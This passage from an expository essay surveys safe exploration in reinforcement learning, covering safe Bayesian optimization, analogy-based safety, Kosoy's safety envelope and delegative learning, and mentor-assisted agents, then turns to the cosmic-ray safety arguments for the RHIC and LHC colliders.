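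Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found the same gap between theorem and practice throughout this family of algorithms, which engineers use to tune controllers on real machines. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the proven $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2, which removed the safety guarantee. In their simulations, such rules failed significantly even on fairly easy problems. Using the proven $\beta_t$ requires the norm bound $B$, which they know of no way to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they supplied a wrong bound, the algorithm chose unsafe settings.

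Their own algorithm bases safety only on a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which someone still has to supply. This is an improvement because an engineer can sometimes get a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, whereas the norm has no comparably plain meaning.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the norm from the data, with statistical guarantees. They used the method to tune a controller safely on a real inverted pendulum. This weakens the assumption but can't remove it. A rover that has seen only gentle slopes over 50 metres would have made the same measurements if a cliff began at metre 51, so any estimate of roughness needs a premise that connects measured ground with unmeasured ground.

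Three papers from 2026 still rely on such premises. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends safe exploration to environments with random outcomes and to unfamiliar objects. It drops the explicit Lipschitz step and relies on the Gaussian process's own intervals, but a designer still has to choose the distance over which values stay correlated, and that distance serves much the same purpose as $L$. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a safe starting set, since otherwise nothing would constrain the agent's first action. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

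### Practising on a low rope

Evidence from one place can also apply to another place far away. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) starts with the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone planning such a walk would want to practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

Their agent receives a function that pairs each outcome of an action in one state with the matching outcome of an action in another. For example, it pairs a slip to the left on the low rope with a slip to the left on the high one. The agent also receives a number $\Delta$ that limits how much the probabilities can differ:

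$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\le\Delta .$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $\alpha(s')$ is the matching outcome of action $\tilde a$ in state $\tilde s$. If the ropes behave identically, $\Delta$ is 0, and every step on the low rope is as informative as one on the high rope.

The agent also needs a number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome has probability at least $\tau$. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and the ropes are identical. If a particular step could cause a fall, the chance of practising it 100 times without falling would be at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent. Without $\tau$, no amount of practice could exclude a fall that happens one time in a million.

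The ropes may differ by at most $\Delta=\tau/4$, which is 0.025 here. A fall with a probability of at least 0.1 on the high rope then has a probability of at least 0.075 on the low one, so practice would still reveal it. If wind at a thousand feet turned one safe step in ten into a fall, the true difference would be 0.2. A $\Delta$ large enough to cover this difference would stop the agent from relying on the low rope, but if $\Delta$ were set to 0, the agent would walk the high rope with false confidence.

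Roderick and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, their agent never takes a dangerous action. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is also at most polynomial in the size of the problem and the other relevant quantities. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, starts in a safe region and can travel between safe states reasonably quickly.

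Their last assumption is close to the claim about clues. They assume that whenever a safe action lies just outside the region the agent has certified, there is a way back from it whose every step has a close enough analogue inside that region. So every harmless action that the best safe policy might need has a safe test. Roderick and colleagues argue that the guarantee requires this, because without it the agent might stop expanding its safe region and permanently do worse than it could. The theorem therefore assumes that safe tests exist and shows how an agent can find and use them.

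Like SafeMDP, the agent enters only places from which it can return. In the room with the one-way door, it would stay where it is even if the lamp had flashed green a thousand times, and in the treasure world it would lose half the available value. The return rule protects the agent from craters, but it also forbids irreversible steps that Kosoy's definition of a trap would allow.

In one experiment, the agent had to jump between five islands in a grid, each surrounded by dangerous cells. In another, it played a platform game in which a bad jump could make failure unavoidable several moves before the agent landed. The designers specified the analogies. In the game, for instance, the same action had similar effects on two stretches of ice, but not on ice and sand.

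| Algorithm | Unsafe states reached in the grid | Unsafe states reached in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Roderick and colleagues' agent | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, which explores only where reward looks possible | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores exhaustively | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

Knowing which states were alike didn't protect the three unsafe algorithms, which had the same analogies but no rule requiring an agent to gather evidence before taking a step. When Roderick and colleagues added that rule to R-Max and ε-greedy, neither reached an unsafe state, though both took far more poor steps before settling on a good policy.

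### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has described the general pattern, in which some priors that contain traps are learnable because the agent can study its environment in a way that is predictably safe and sure to reveal enough about the irreversible transitions. She thinks people often do this intuitively. In her "expanding safety envelope", each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that lose no long-term value if that hypothesis is true. For every state, the list must include at least one action that is optimal there once the agent cares about a long enough future.

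Suppose an agent starts in a room with a bell and a blue door. The blue door may lead to a hall with a gauge and a red door. The agent receives a reward of ¼ per turn in the room, ½ in the hall, and 1 in the workshop, while in the pit it receives 0 forever. It can go back from the hall to the room. The agent has three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Bell | Blue door leads to | Gauge | Red door leads to |
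|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Rings | Hall | High | Workshop |
| Red pit | Rings | Hall | Low | Pit |
| Blue pit | Silent | Pit | | |

The procedure runs in rounds:

1. The agent chooses at random among the actions that appear on all three lists, which at first are waiting and trying the bell. If the bell is silent, the blue-pit hypothesis is true and the agent already knows its best policy, which is to stay.
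2. If the bell rings, two hypotheses remain, and the blue door is on both of their lists. The agent can now go into the hall and read the gauge.
3. If the gauge is high, only the workshop hypothesis remains, so the red door is safe. If it is low, the agent stays in the hall, where it earns the most it can.

The agent reaches an optimal policy under every hypothesis without risking a pit. This works even if the gauge is unreliable, because the agent can keep reading it for as long as it likes. Without the gauge, however, the red door is on only one of the two lists, and the agent can't safely change that. It stays in the hall, and under the workshop hypothesis it forgoes half the value. At the two-button panel, when time is about to run out, the lists have no action in common. Kosoy says that an agent with no permitted action "explodes", which means the method can't handle that prior.

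This partly answers Taylor's worry that the idea amounts to assuming traps are avoidable, because someone can run the procedure on a list of hypotheses and see whether it succeeds. Kosoy argues that the calculation is feasible. Under each hypothesis, an agent that chooses randomly among the permitted actions ends up circulating within some set of states. These sets don't overlap, so there can't be more of them than there are states. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves a related result, in which the safe zone only grows and the model of the environment only improves, until both settle.

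However, an action stays off the shared list as long as it is fatal under any surviving hypothesis, no matter how improbable. With a universal prior, every untried action is fatal under some hypothesis, so the envelope never expands. Kosoy suggests looking for the most probable subset of hypotheses on which the method works, and speculates that finding the best subset may be infeasible but finding a nearly best one is feasible. An agent that relied on such a subset could still fall into a trap under a hypothesis it had left out, so this approach fits the modest version of the claim.

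She generalizes this into a rule that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty that is easy to resolve and pessimistic about uncertainty that is hard to resolve. SafeMDP already follows this rule by using the upper bound to choose measurements and the lower bound to choose where to drive.

### Why the general check is hard

Kosoy reports that deciding whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard, even when all the hypotheses are listed in full. To see why, suppose an agent walks past a row of switches once, setting each one up or down, and can't go back. Each hypothesis names three correct settings, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up". If the agent makes at least one of them, it gets a reward of 1 per turn forever after the last switch. Otherwise it gets 0. A lamp comes on at the first correct setting. After that, the agent's choices don't affect its reward, so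 it may as well decide in advance how to set each switch if the lamp is still dark.

There are 100 equally probable hypotheses, and an agent that knew the true one could always earn 1. The prior is therefore learnable only if one sequence of settings succeeds under all 100. If none does, the average regret is at least 0.01 at every horizon. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is the satisfiability problem with three terms per clause, which is NP-complete.

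The same example shows why approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is hard. If a perfect sequence exists, its expected value is 1, while any sequence that fails under even one hypothesis gets at most 0.99. An algorithm that always came within less than 0.01 of the best value would therefore find a perfect sequence whenever one existed, which would solve the satisfiability problem. This agrees with Kosoy's reported result for deterministic hypotheses, where the accuracy that is hard to reach is at least on the order of one divided by the number of hypotheses. But when there are no traps, posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

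Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, study a problem closely related to Kosoy's check. They ask whether an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in can get its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes in all of them. Success means meeting a condition on which states keep recurring, such as eventually staying out of danger for good. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. But if the number of environments is fixed, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. The difficulty thus comes from the number of possible environments, and the calculation is much easier for an agent that has safely ruled out most of them.

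These results concern the worst case over all priors. They don't imply that a rover needs exponential time to judge a hillside, because SafeMDP's smoothness assumption gives it a simple test for each place.

### Whether natural laws can carry evidence further

Kosoy has suggested that natural laws resemble analytic functions. If they do, exact measurements near home would be enough, in principle, to work out dangers far beyond the next few metres, because no law could have an exception that applied only in distant places.

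But measurements are never exact. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_{10}$ stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but reaches 262,087 at $x=2$. Adding $0.000001\,T_{10}(x)$ to a law therefore changes it by at most a millionth on the interval, but by about 0.26 at 2. Suppose an agent finds a constant safety margin of 0.2 throughout the interval. The margin at 2 could also be 0.2, but if the true law subtracts this small term, the margin there is about −0.06 and going there is fatal.

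The agent's measurements give it only very weak evidence about which hypothesis is true. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.001, and the agent spreads its measurements evenly over the interval, it needs about 28 million of them to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 between these hypotheses. A higher-degree polynomial makes the problem worse, since a millionth of $T_{20}$ is about 137,000 at $x=2$. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that in general, values measured with any error imply "no bounds whatsoever" on an analytic function elsewhere.

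Mathematicians can partly limit the error by assuming a bound on the function's size. In one of Trefethen's cases, the bound holds on a disk of radius 100 in the complex plane. If the agent knows the function to six correct digits on the disk of radius 1, it can get three correct digits at a distance of 10 from the center. In another case, the bound holds on a strip two units wide that has one end and extends forever in the other direction, and the agent knows the function only at that end. To get three correct digits about 6.3 units along the strip, it would have to start with 45,000 correct digits.

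In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) calculate how accurately a function can be extrapolated from measurements on the interval from −1 to 1, and prove that no method can do substantially better. For a class of functions that includes $1/(1+x^2)$, measuring a hundred times more precisely reduces the error at $x=1.2$ by a factor of only about four, and from $x=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ onwards the error can't be controlled at all.

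An analytic function can also imitate an "if" clause. The function

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-3)}}$$

is analytic, yet it is below $10^{-17}$ everywhere up to $x=1$ and practically 1 at $x=4$. An agent that stayed below 1 would need instruments accurate to about seventeen decimal places to notice that anything was going to change.

Physicists who extrapolate successfully usually assume far more than analyticity. If an agent knows that a law is quadratic, a change of at most a millionth on the interval can change the law by at most seven millionths at $x=2$. If it knows only that the law is a polynomial of degree ten or less, the change at $x=2$ can be as large as 0.26. The data are equally precise in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior restriction to simple laws. Kosoy's suggestion therefore works best for laws with few adjustable constants, whose values an agent can determine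 in safe conditions.

The rover needs much less than this because it measures again at every stop. Each extrapolation has to hold only for the next few metres, and errors don't build up. An agent that faces a single irreversible step can't take another measurement partway through.

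## An adviser who already avoids the traps

An agent that can't safely test an irreversible step may still be able to watch someone who knows which steps are safe. If a person who avoids traps takes an action, the action probably isn't a trap. In 2019, Kosoy based a learning method on this idea, delegative reinforcement learning. Kosoy's agent comes close to the best attainable value even if its adviser usually makes mediocre choices, whereas Mentee, the agent that let a mentor explore for it, was guaranteed only to match its mentor in the long run.

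### Handing over a turn

On each turn, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which affects the world exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the action and the result.

Kosoy calls an adviser sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that loses long-term value and it takes a best long-term action with probability above some fixed number $\varepsilon$. Its other actions need not be useful. As Kosoy explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, she had earlier set a stricter requirement that the optimal action be the adviser's most likely choice.

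The agent starts with $N$ equally probable hypotheses. Each describes both how the world responds and how the adviser behaves, and the adviser is sane under all of them. The agent then works as follows:

1. It chooses its actions by posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at fixed intervals.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would never take that action here according to any surviving hypothesis. If so, it delegates. Otherwise it acts.
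3. After each turn, it updates its probabilities and drops every hypothesis that has fallen below a small threshold $\eta$.

The check works because a sane adviser never enters a trap. If the adviser might take an action under every surviving hypothesis, the action is safe under all of them. In Kosoy's expanding safety envelope, an agent could get stuck when its hypotheses had too few safe actions in common. Here the agent can instead let the adviser act and learn from what the adviser does.

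Without the threshold, one absurd hypothesis could keep the agent asking forever. But the threshold can also make the agent drop the true hypothesis, with probability up to about $\eta N$.

With suitable settings, and once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is less than

$$C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

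where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ reflects how costly non-fatal mistakes are. A horizon a hundred times longer divides this bound by about 3.2. It also multiplies the number of delegations by about 3.2, so the agent delegates on a much smaller share of its turns.

The agent rarely delegates because each delegation is informative. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so watching the adviser reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. That uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the agent delegates on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times.

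### A machine with three levers

Suppose a machine has a left, a middle and a right lever. The good lever gives a reward of 0.8 each time someone pulls it, the poor one gives 0.2, and the third jams the machine, so that every later reward is 0. The agent considers all six arrangements of the levers equally likely. It knows that the adviser pulls the good lever on 30 per cent of turns, the poor one on 70 per cent, and never the one that jams the machine.

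At first every lever is a trap under some arrangement, so the agent delegates. The adviser pulls the middle lever and earns 0.2. Two arrangements remain, with even odds. Either the left lever jams the machine and the right one is good, or the reverse. Further pulls of the middle lever don't change these odds, because the adviser is equally likely to make them in both cases. But when the adviser first pulls the right lever, the agent learns that it is safe and pulls it from then on.

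This takes 3.3 delegations on average, with less than a one in a thousand chance of taking more than 20. Afterwards the agent earns 0.8 a turn, while an agent that always delegated would average 0.38. The general bound is much looser. Even if $C$ were 1, the bound would fall below 0.1 for this machine only if the horizon were longer than five billion turns.

The agent also concludes that the left lever is the trap, although nobody has pulled it. It can conclude this only because it assumed there is exactly one lever of each kind. Suppose instead that it knows about the middle and right levers but has three hypotheses about the left one.

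| Left lever | Chance that the adviser pulls it on a turn | Chance of no pull in 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the machine | 0 | 1 |
| Earns 0.5, but the adviser never uses it | 0 | 1 |
| Earns 1 | 20% | 0.1% |

If the left lever were best, a sane adviser would sometimes pull it. Thirty delegations without a pull therefore reduce the odds of the third hypothesis about 800-fold. They don't change the odds between the first two, so the agent never learns whether the left lever is a trap. It doesn't need to, because the right lever is better in either case. The agent needs evidence about the best action to achieve low regret, but it can remain ignorant about the others.

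### What happens when the adviser isn't sane

Suppose the adviser pulls the jamming lever once in a thousand turns, whichever lever it is. Under every hypothesis, the adviser might now pull any of the three levers, so all three pass the agent's check. The agent picks one of the six arrangements at random and, without ever delegating, pulls the lever that is best under it. This jams the machine with a probability of one third.

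A stricter check could disregard actions that the adviser takes on fewer than one turn in a hundred. But delegating would still be risky, since the adviser would have a 63 per cent chance of jamming the machine within 1,000 delegations. The number of delegations grows with the horizon, so the adviser's error rate has to shrink as the horizon lengthens.

An adviser can also be too timid. If it only pulls the middle lever, the odds between the other two stay even no matter how often the agent delegates. The agent can't safely try either, and it earns 0.6 less per turn than an agent that knows the machine.

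Kosoy has acknowledged that the condition about traps is especially hard to meet when delay is dangerous. If a leak may destroy the machine on any turn until someone repairs it, each turn of delay lowers expected long-term value, so a sane adviser would have to start the best available repair immediately.

### Asking for help with unfamiliar cases

Kosoy's proof covers a finite number of states, but a doctor never sees exactly the same patient twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows inputs that never repeat. On each turn the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that turn, and the product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

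The agent never observes payoffs, because in real life people see whether an accident happens but not how probable it was. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and his coauthors want regret to go to zero as the number of turns $T$ grows, while the share of turns on which the agent asks the mentor for help also goes to zero.

They assume what they call local generalization, meaning that advice about one input remains useful for similar inputs. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu_t$ is the payoff on turn $t$, there is a number $L$ such that

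$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

For example, if two X-rays differ only in the size of a spot, 3 mm on one and 3.1 mm on the other, and $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, then using the advice about the first for the second adds at most 0.001 to the risk. This assumption limits how fast advice becomes unreliable with distance, rather than how fast danger changes, as the rover's smoothness assumption did. The agent doesn't have to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, these two spots would have to be far apart by that measure.

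Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of turns on which an agent asks for advice goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, they divide the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use advice about one section to learn which action is safe in another.

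Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million turns and $L=1$, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, so the agent guesses there and is wrong on about 450,000 turns. A wrong guess has an average risk of only one in 40,000. But the chance of surviving all of them is about

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25},$$

or one in 77,000. Each section works like a two-button panel with low stakes, and the agent faces thousands of them.

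The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to follow a pattern the agent can learn. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than $c$" are one such class, provided the inputs aren't too concentrated around particular values. A few answers then narrow down $c$ for all X-rays, whereas in the negative example each answer covered only one section.

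The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor on randomly chosen turns, and reduces the weight of policies that gave the wrong answer. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The first procedure limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm from each one, because the agent relies only on advice from nearby cases. Together they bring the total regret and the share of turns on which the agent asks to zero.

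This result covers only survival. In a 2026 journal paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend it to reward. They compare the agent and the mentor in separate runs from the same start, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven has nearly the greatest possible regret. They show that the same algorithm also has low regret in this sense. Roughly, if the agent's departures from the mentor's behavior have almost no total effect on where the agent ends up, the agent can't lose much reward either.

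However, the guarantee takes effect very slowly when inputs have many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on both the average loss per turn and the share of turns with a question shrink like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. After a million turns this is 3 per cent for one feature and 53 per cent for ten. With ten features, it takes $10^{22}$ turns to reach 10 per cent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

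They also acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In later tests with a video game, Plaut and other coworkers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand wall, then moved the coin. Sophisticated novelty detectors did badly at noticing the change. A simple rule, asking for help when a level was taking too long, worked better. But that rule wouldn't protect an agent from a trap it reaches in its first few moves.

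### Where the adviser's knowledge comes from

These theorems assume an adviser who already avoids traps, so they don't explain how anyone learned where the traps are. In an online discussion, one commenter asked Kosoy why she would assume such an adviser. The commenter thought that judging which of the agent's actions were catastrophic would require understanding much of the agent's model of the world.

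Kosoy argues that prior knowledge isn't such a strong assumption, since people already have it for any task a person can do. The difficulty is transferring it to the agent. A surgeon doesn't have to rediscover which arteries are dangerous to cut, and much of what surgeons know comes from evolution, teachers and books.

This is a good reply for familiar tasks, but it only partly supports the claim about clues. Other people are part of an agent's environment, so their behavior is evidence the agent can get safely. But if they know that a mushroom is poisonous because someone ate it and died, the first person to eat it had no such evidence. Having an adviser explains how later agents avoid the trap, but the original discovery may still have been fatal.

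Seeing an adviser avoid an action is also weaker evidence than seeing the adviser take it. Suppose an adviser avoids every trap but also avoids half of all harmless actions out of habit. Avoidance then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it moves even odds of a trap only to 2 to 1. If the adviser takes the action, the odds of a trap fall to zero. If the adviser is obeying a taboo that would exist whether or not the action was harmful, the agent learns nothing from the avoidance, and ten advisers brought up with the same taboo provide no more evidence than one.

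Kosoy also suggested in discussion that the conditions could apply to the adviser's beliefs about the world instead of the world itself. The agent would then do as well as possible according to those beliefs, so building it would be the best strategy from the adviser's point of view. This assumption is more realistic, but if the adviser is confidently wrong about a trap, the agent can enter it without violating the guarantee.

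### Options that the adviser has never faced

Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser by choosing the adviser's good actions more consistently. But a series of familiar actions can lead to a state the adviser has never encountered, and her proof requires the adviser to be sane in every state, including those. For example, a pilot who has flown only below 10,000 metres would have to know which maneuvers are safe at 30,000.

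New actions cause a different problem. Suppose the machine gets a fourth lever, and the adviser, who has never used one like it, leaves it alone. The adviser would do this whether the lever was a trap or the best of the four, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the agent still assumes the adviser is sane, it will treat 30 turns without a pull as strong evidence that the new lever isn't the best.

Designers could instead train a model to predict what a trusted person would do, and penalize the agent for departing from the model's predictions. Developers of language models use a penalty of this kind. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it isn't a reliable safeguard for an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. One possible reason is that the model would treat an action as unusual but possible even if the adviser would never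 take it. For example, after 30 turns in which the adviser never touched the left lever, Laplace's rule still gives a 3 per cent chance of a pull on the next turn.

An agent with no mentor may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study such an agent, which can fall back on a safe option such as doing nothing. Abstaining wouldn't work at the two-button panel, because of the deadline.

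A mentor with no clue about where the buttons lead wouldn't help at the panel either. If the mentor guesses button A, the agent presses A too. Plaut and his coauthors measure regret against the mentor's performance, so the agent has no regret even if A leads to Hell.

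## Particle colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

In the online discussion of universal priors, one commenter described two physical theories, P1 and P2, that both fit every observation so far. An experiment could distinguish between them, but it would destroy the universe if P1 is true. The commenter concluded that the decision whether to run it must depend on the correct prior.

A simplicity prior counts heavily against the exception for our sun, but it doesn't settle this case, because P1 and P2 could both be simple and differ only in the value of one constant. If P1 takes two more bits to specify than P2, its odds are 1 to 4, so the experiment has a 20 per cent chance of ending the universe.

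The commenter is right if the theories differ only about that experiment. But if P1 is a general law, it predicts the same disaster wherever the same conditions occur naturally. Physicists relied on this reasoning when people feared that two particle colliders might destroy the Earth.

### The feared disasters

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides gold nuclei. Before it started, the physicist Frank Wilczek publicly discussed the idea that it might create a dangerous new form of matter. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he called such a disaster "not plausible", but his comments led to a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. Similar fears later arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, which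 collides particles at higher energies.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three possible disasters. The first was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The second involved a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth. The third was a tiny black hole that settled inside the Earth and swallowed it.

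### Counting nature's collisions

Cosmic rays are fast nuclei, mostly single protons, that constantly strike the Earth from space. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues compare them with the LHC's planned proton collisions:

1. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on with 7 TeV each, so all 14 TeV is available to make new particles. (One TeV is a trillion electronvolts, about a thousand times the energy in a proton's mass.) When a cosmic ray of energy $E$ hits a proton at rest, most of its energy carries the debris forward, and only about $\sqrt{2m_pc^2E}$ is available, where $m_p$ is the proton's mass. To match 14 TeV, a cosmic ray needs about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy.
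2. About $5\times10^{-14}$ cosmic rays of at least $10^{17}$ electronvolts hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than $3\times10^{22}$.
3. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about $10^{17}$ collisions over the planned life of the experiments. Nature has therefore already run about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth.
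4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through about a billion programmes. All the stars in the visible universe together have been through about $10^{31}$.

Suppose P1 gives each programme a probability $q$ of destroying the body where it happens, while P2 gives it none. If $K$ programmes have happened without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{no disaster}\mid \text{P1})}{P(\text{no disaster}\mid \text{P2})}=(1-q)^K\approx e^{-qK}.$$

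If each programme carried a 1 per cent risk, the Earth's record alone would give a ratio of $e^{-1000}$, which no reasonable prior could outweigh. If the risk were one in a million, the Earth's record would give a ratio of $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, which is very weak evidence. The Sun's billion programmes bring the ratio for that smaller risk down to $e^{-1000}$ too.

The counts are even higher for vacuum decay, because a bubble that started anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light could have reached us by now, would already have destroyed us. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 estimate by the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees and found that about $10^{47}$ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above have happened in that region, while RHIC would produce about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in ten years. They therefore put the probability that RHIC would trigger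 vacuum decay below $2\times10^{-36}$. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the bound rises to $2\times10^{-26}$ if only collisions between such heavy nuclei count.

### Fast debris and slow debris

These counts treat a cosmic-ray collision as equivalent to one in a collider. For vacuum decay that seems reasonable, since a bubble would spread however fast the colliding particles were moving. But strangelets and black holes have to slow down inside a planet before they can consume it. In a collider, the momenta of the two beams cancel, so some products may move slowly, whereas a cosmic ray hits a target at rest and the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. If dangerous objects from cosmic rays always passed through the Earth or broke up on the way, the Earth would have survived whether or not colliders were safe.

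Jaffe and colleagues addressed this for strangelets by considering the Moon. The Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei have been striking other heavy nuclei there for about five billion years. If any of these collisions had left a dangerous strangelet at rest in the soil, the Moon would now be a lump of strange matter. To allow for strangelets that break up before they stop, Jaffe and colleagues assumed that one made on the Moon was a million times less likely to come to rest intact than one made at RHIC.

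| Collisions on the Moon | Number so far | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | $10^{28}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | $10^{23}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | $2\times10^{22}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | $2\times10^{17}$ | 1 (no bound) |

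The bound weakens as we require lunar collisions to resemble RHIC's more closely, because closer matches are rarer, and the Moon provides no bound if the match must be exact. Jaffe and colleagues rely on the first row because they expect strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and think iron is a fair substitute for gold.

Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, sought a bound that would satisfy the skeptic. They assumed that strangelets form only when nuclei as heavy as gold collide at RHIC's energy or above, and always start at rest relative to the collision as a whole. Any strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then be moving fast and break up. But in interstellar space, two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on and leave slow debris. A strangelet made there would drift until a forming star swept it up, and the star's conversion to strange matter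 would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a disaster at RHIC to $2\times10^{-8}$.

This bound would also fail if a strangelet lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest near RHIC and start growing, but decayed long before any star could capture it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, discussed possible flaws in the bounds, but noted that these flaws do not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

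A strangelet that escapes both bounds needs special conditions for its creation and a lifetime within a particular range. As with the exception for our sun, the observations don't count against this hypothesis, and the case against it has to come from elsewhere. But physicists could use tested nuclear physics as well as a general preference for simplicity. Experiments at the older Brookhaven accelerator had shown that each extra proton or neutron makes a clump of particles about 50 times rarer. Jaffe and colleagues added a factor of 5 for each strange quark. A deuteron, a clump of two, forms in about every collision, so a dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons and 22 strange quarks would form with a probability of about

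$$(0.02)^{18}\times(0.2)^{22}\approx10^{-46}$$

per collision. Over RHIC's lifetime that gives a risk of $2\times10^{-35}$. They regarded even this as an overestimate, because it assumes that every such clump turns into a strangelet.

Once RHIC was running, its results provided evidence about the LHC. According to Ellis and colleagues, the particles it produced matched those expected from matter at 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which nearly all strangelets would melt. The matter was also less rich in protons and neutrons than at lower energies, which makes strangelets harder to form. Both results implied that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and the same thermal model fitted the results. This supported the use of iron on the Moon as a stand-in for gold. Like SafeMDP's rover, physicists took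 new measurements before going further, but these came too late to inform the decision to switch on RHIC.

### Black holes that would pass through the Earth

According to ordinary general relativity, gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. But in some theories with extra dimensions, gravity becomes strong at very short distances, and the LHC might make tiny black holes. Physicists expect them to decay within about $10^{-27}$ seconds through Hawking radiation, a quantum process that makes black holes evaporate. They broadly agree that the process is real, but nobody had observed it directly when CERN reviewed the LHC's safety. So Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if the black holes didn't decay, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

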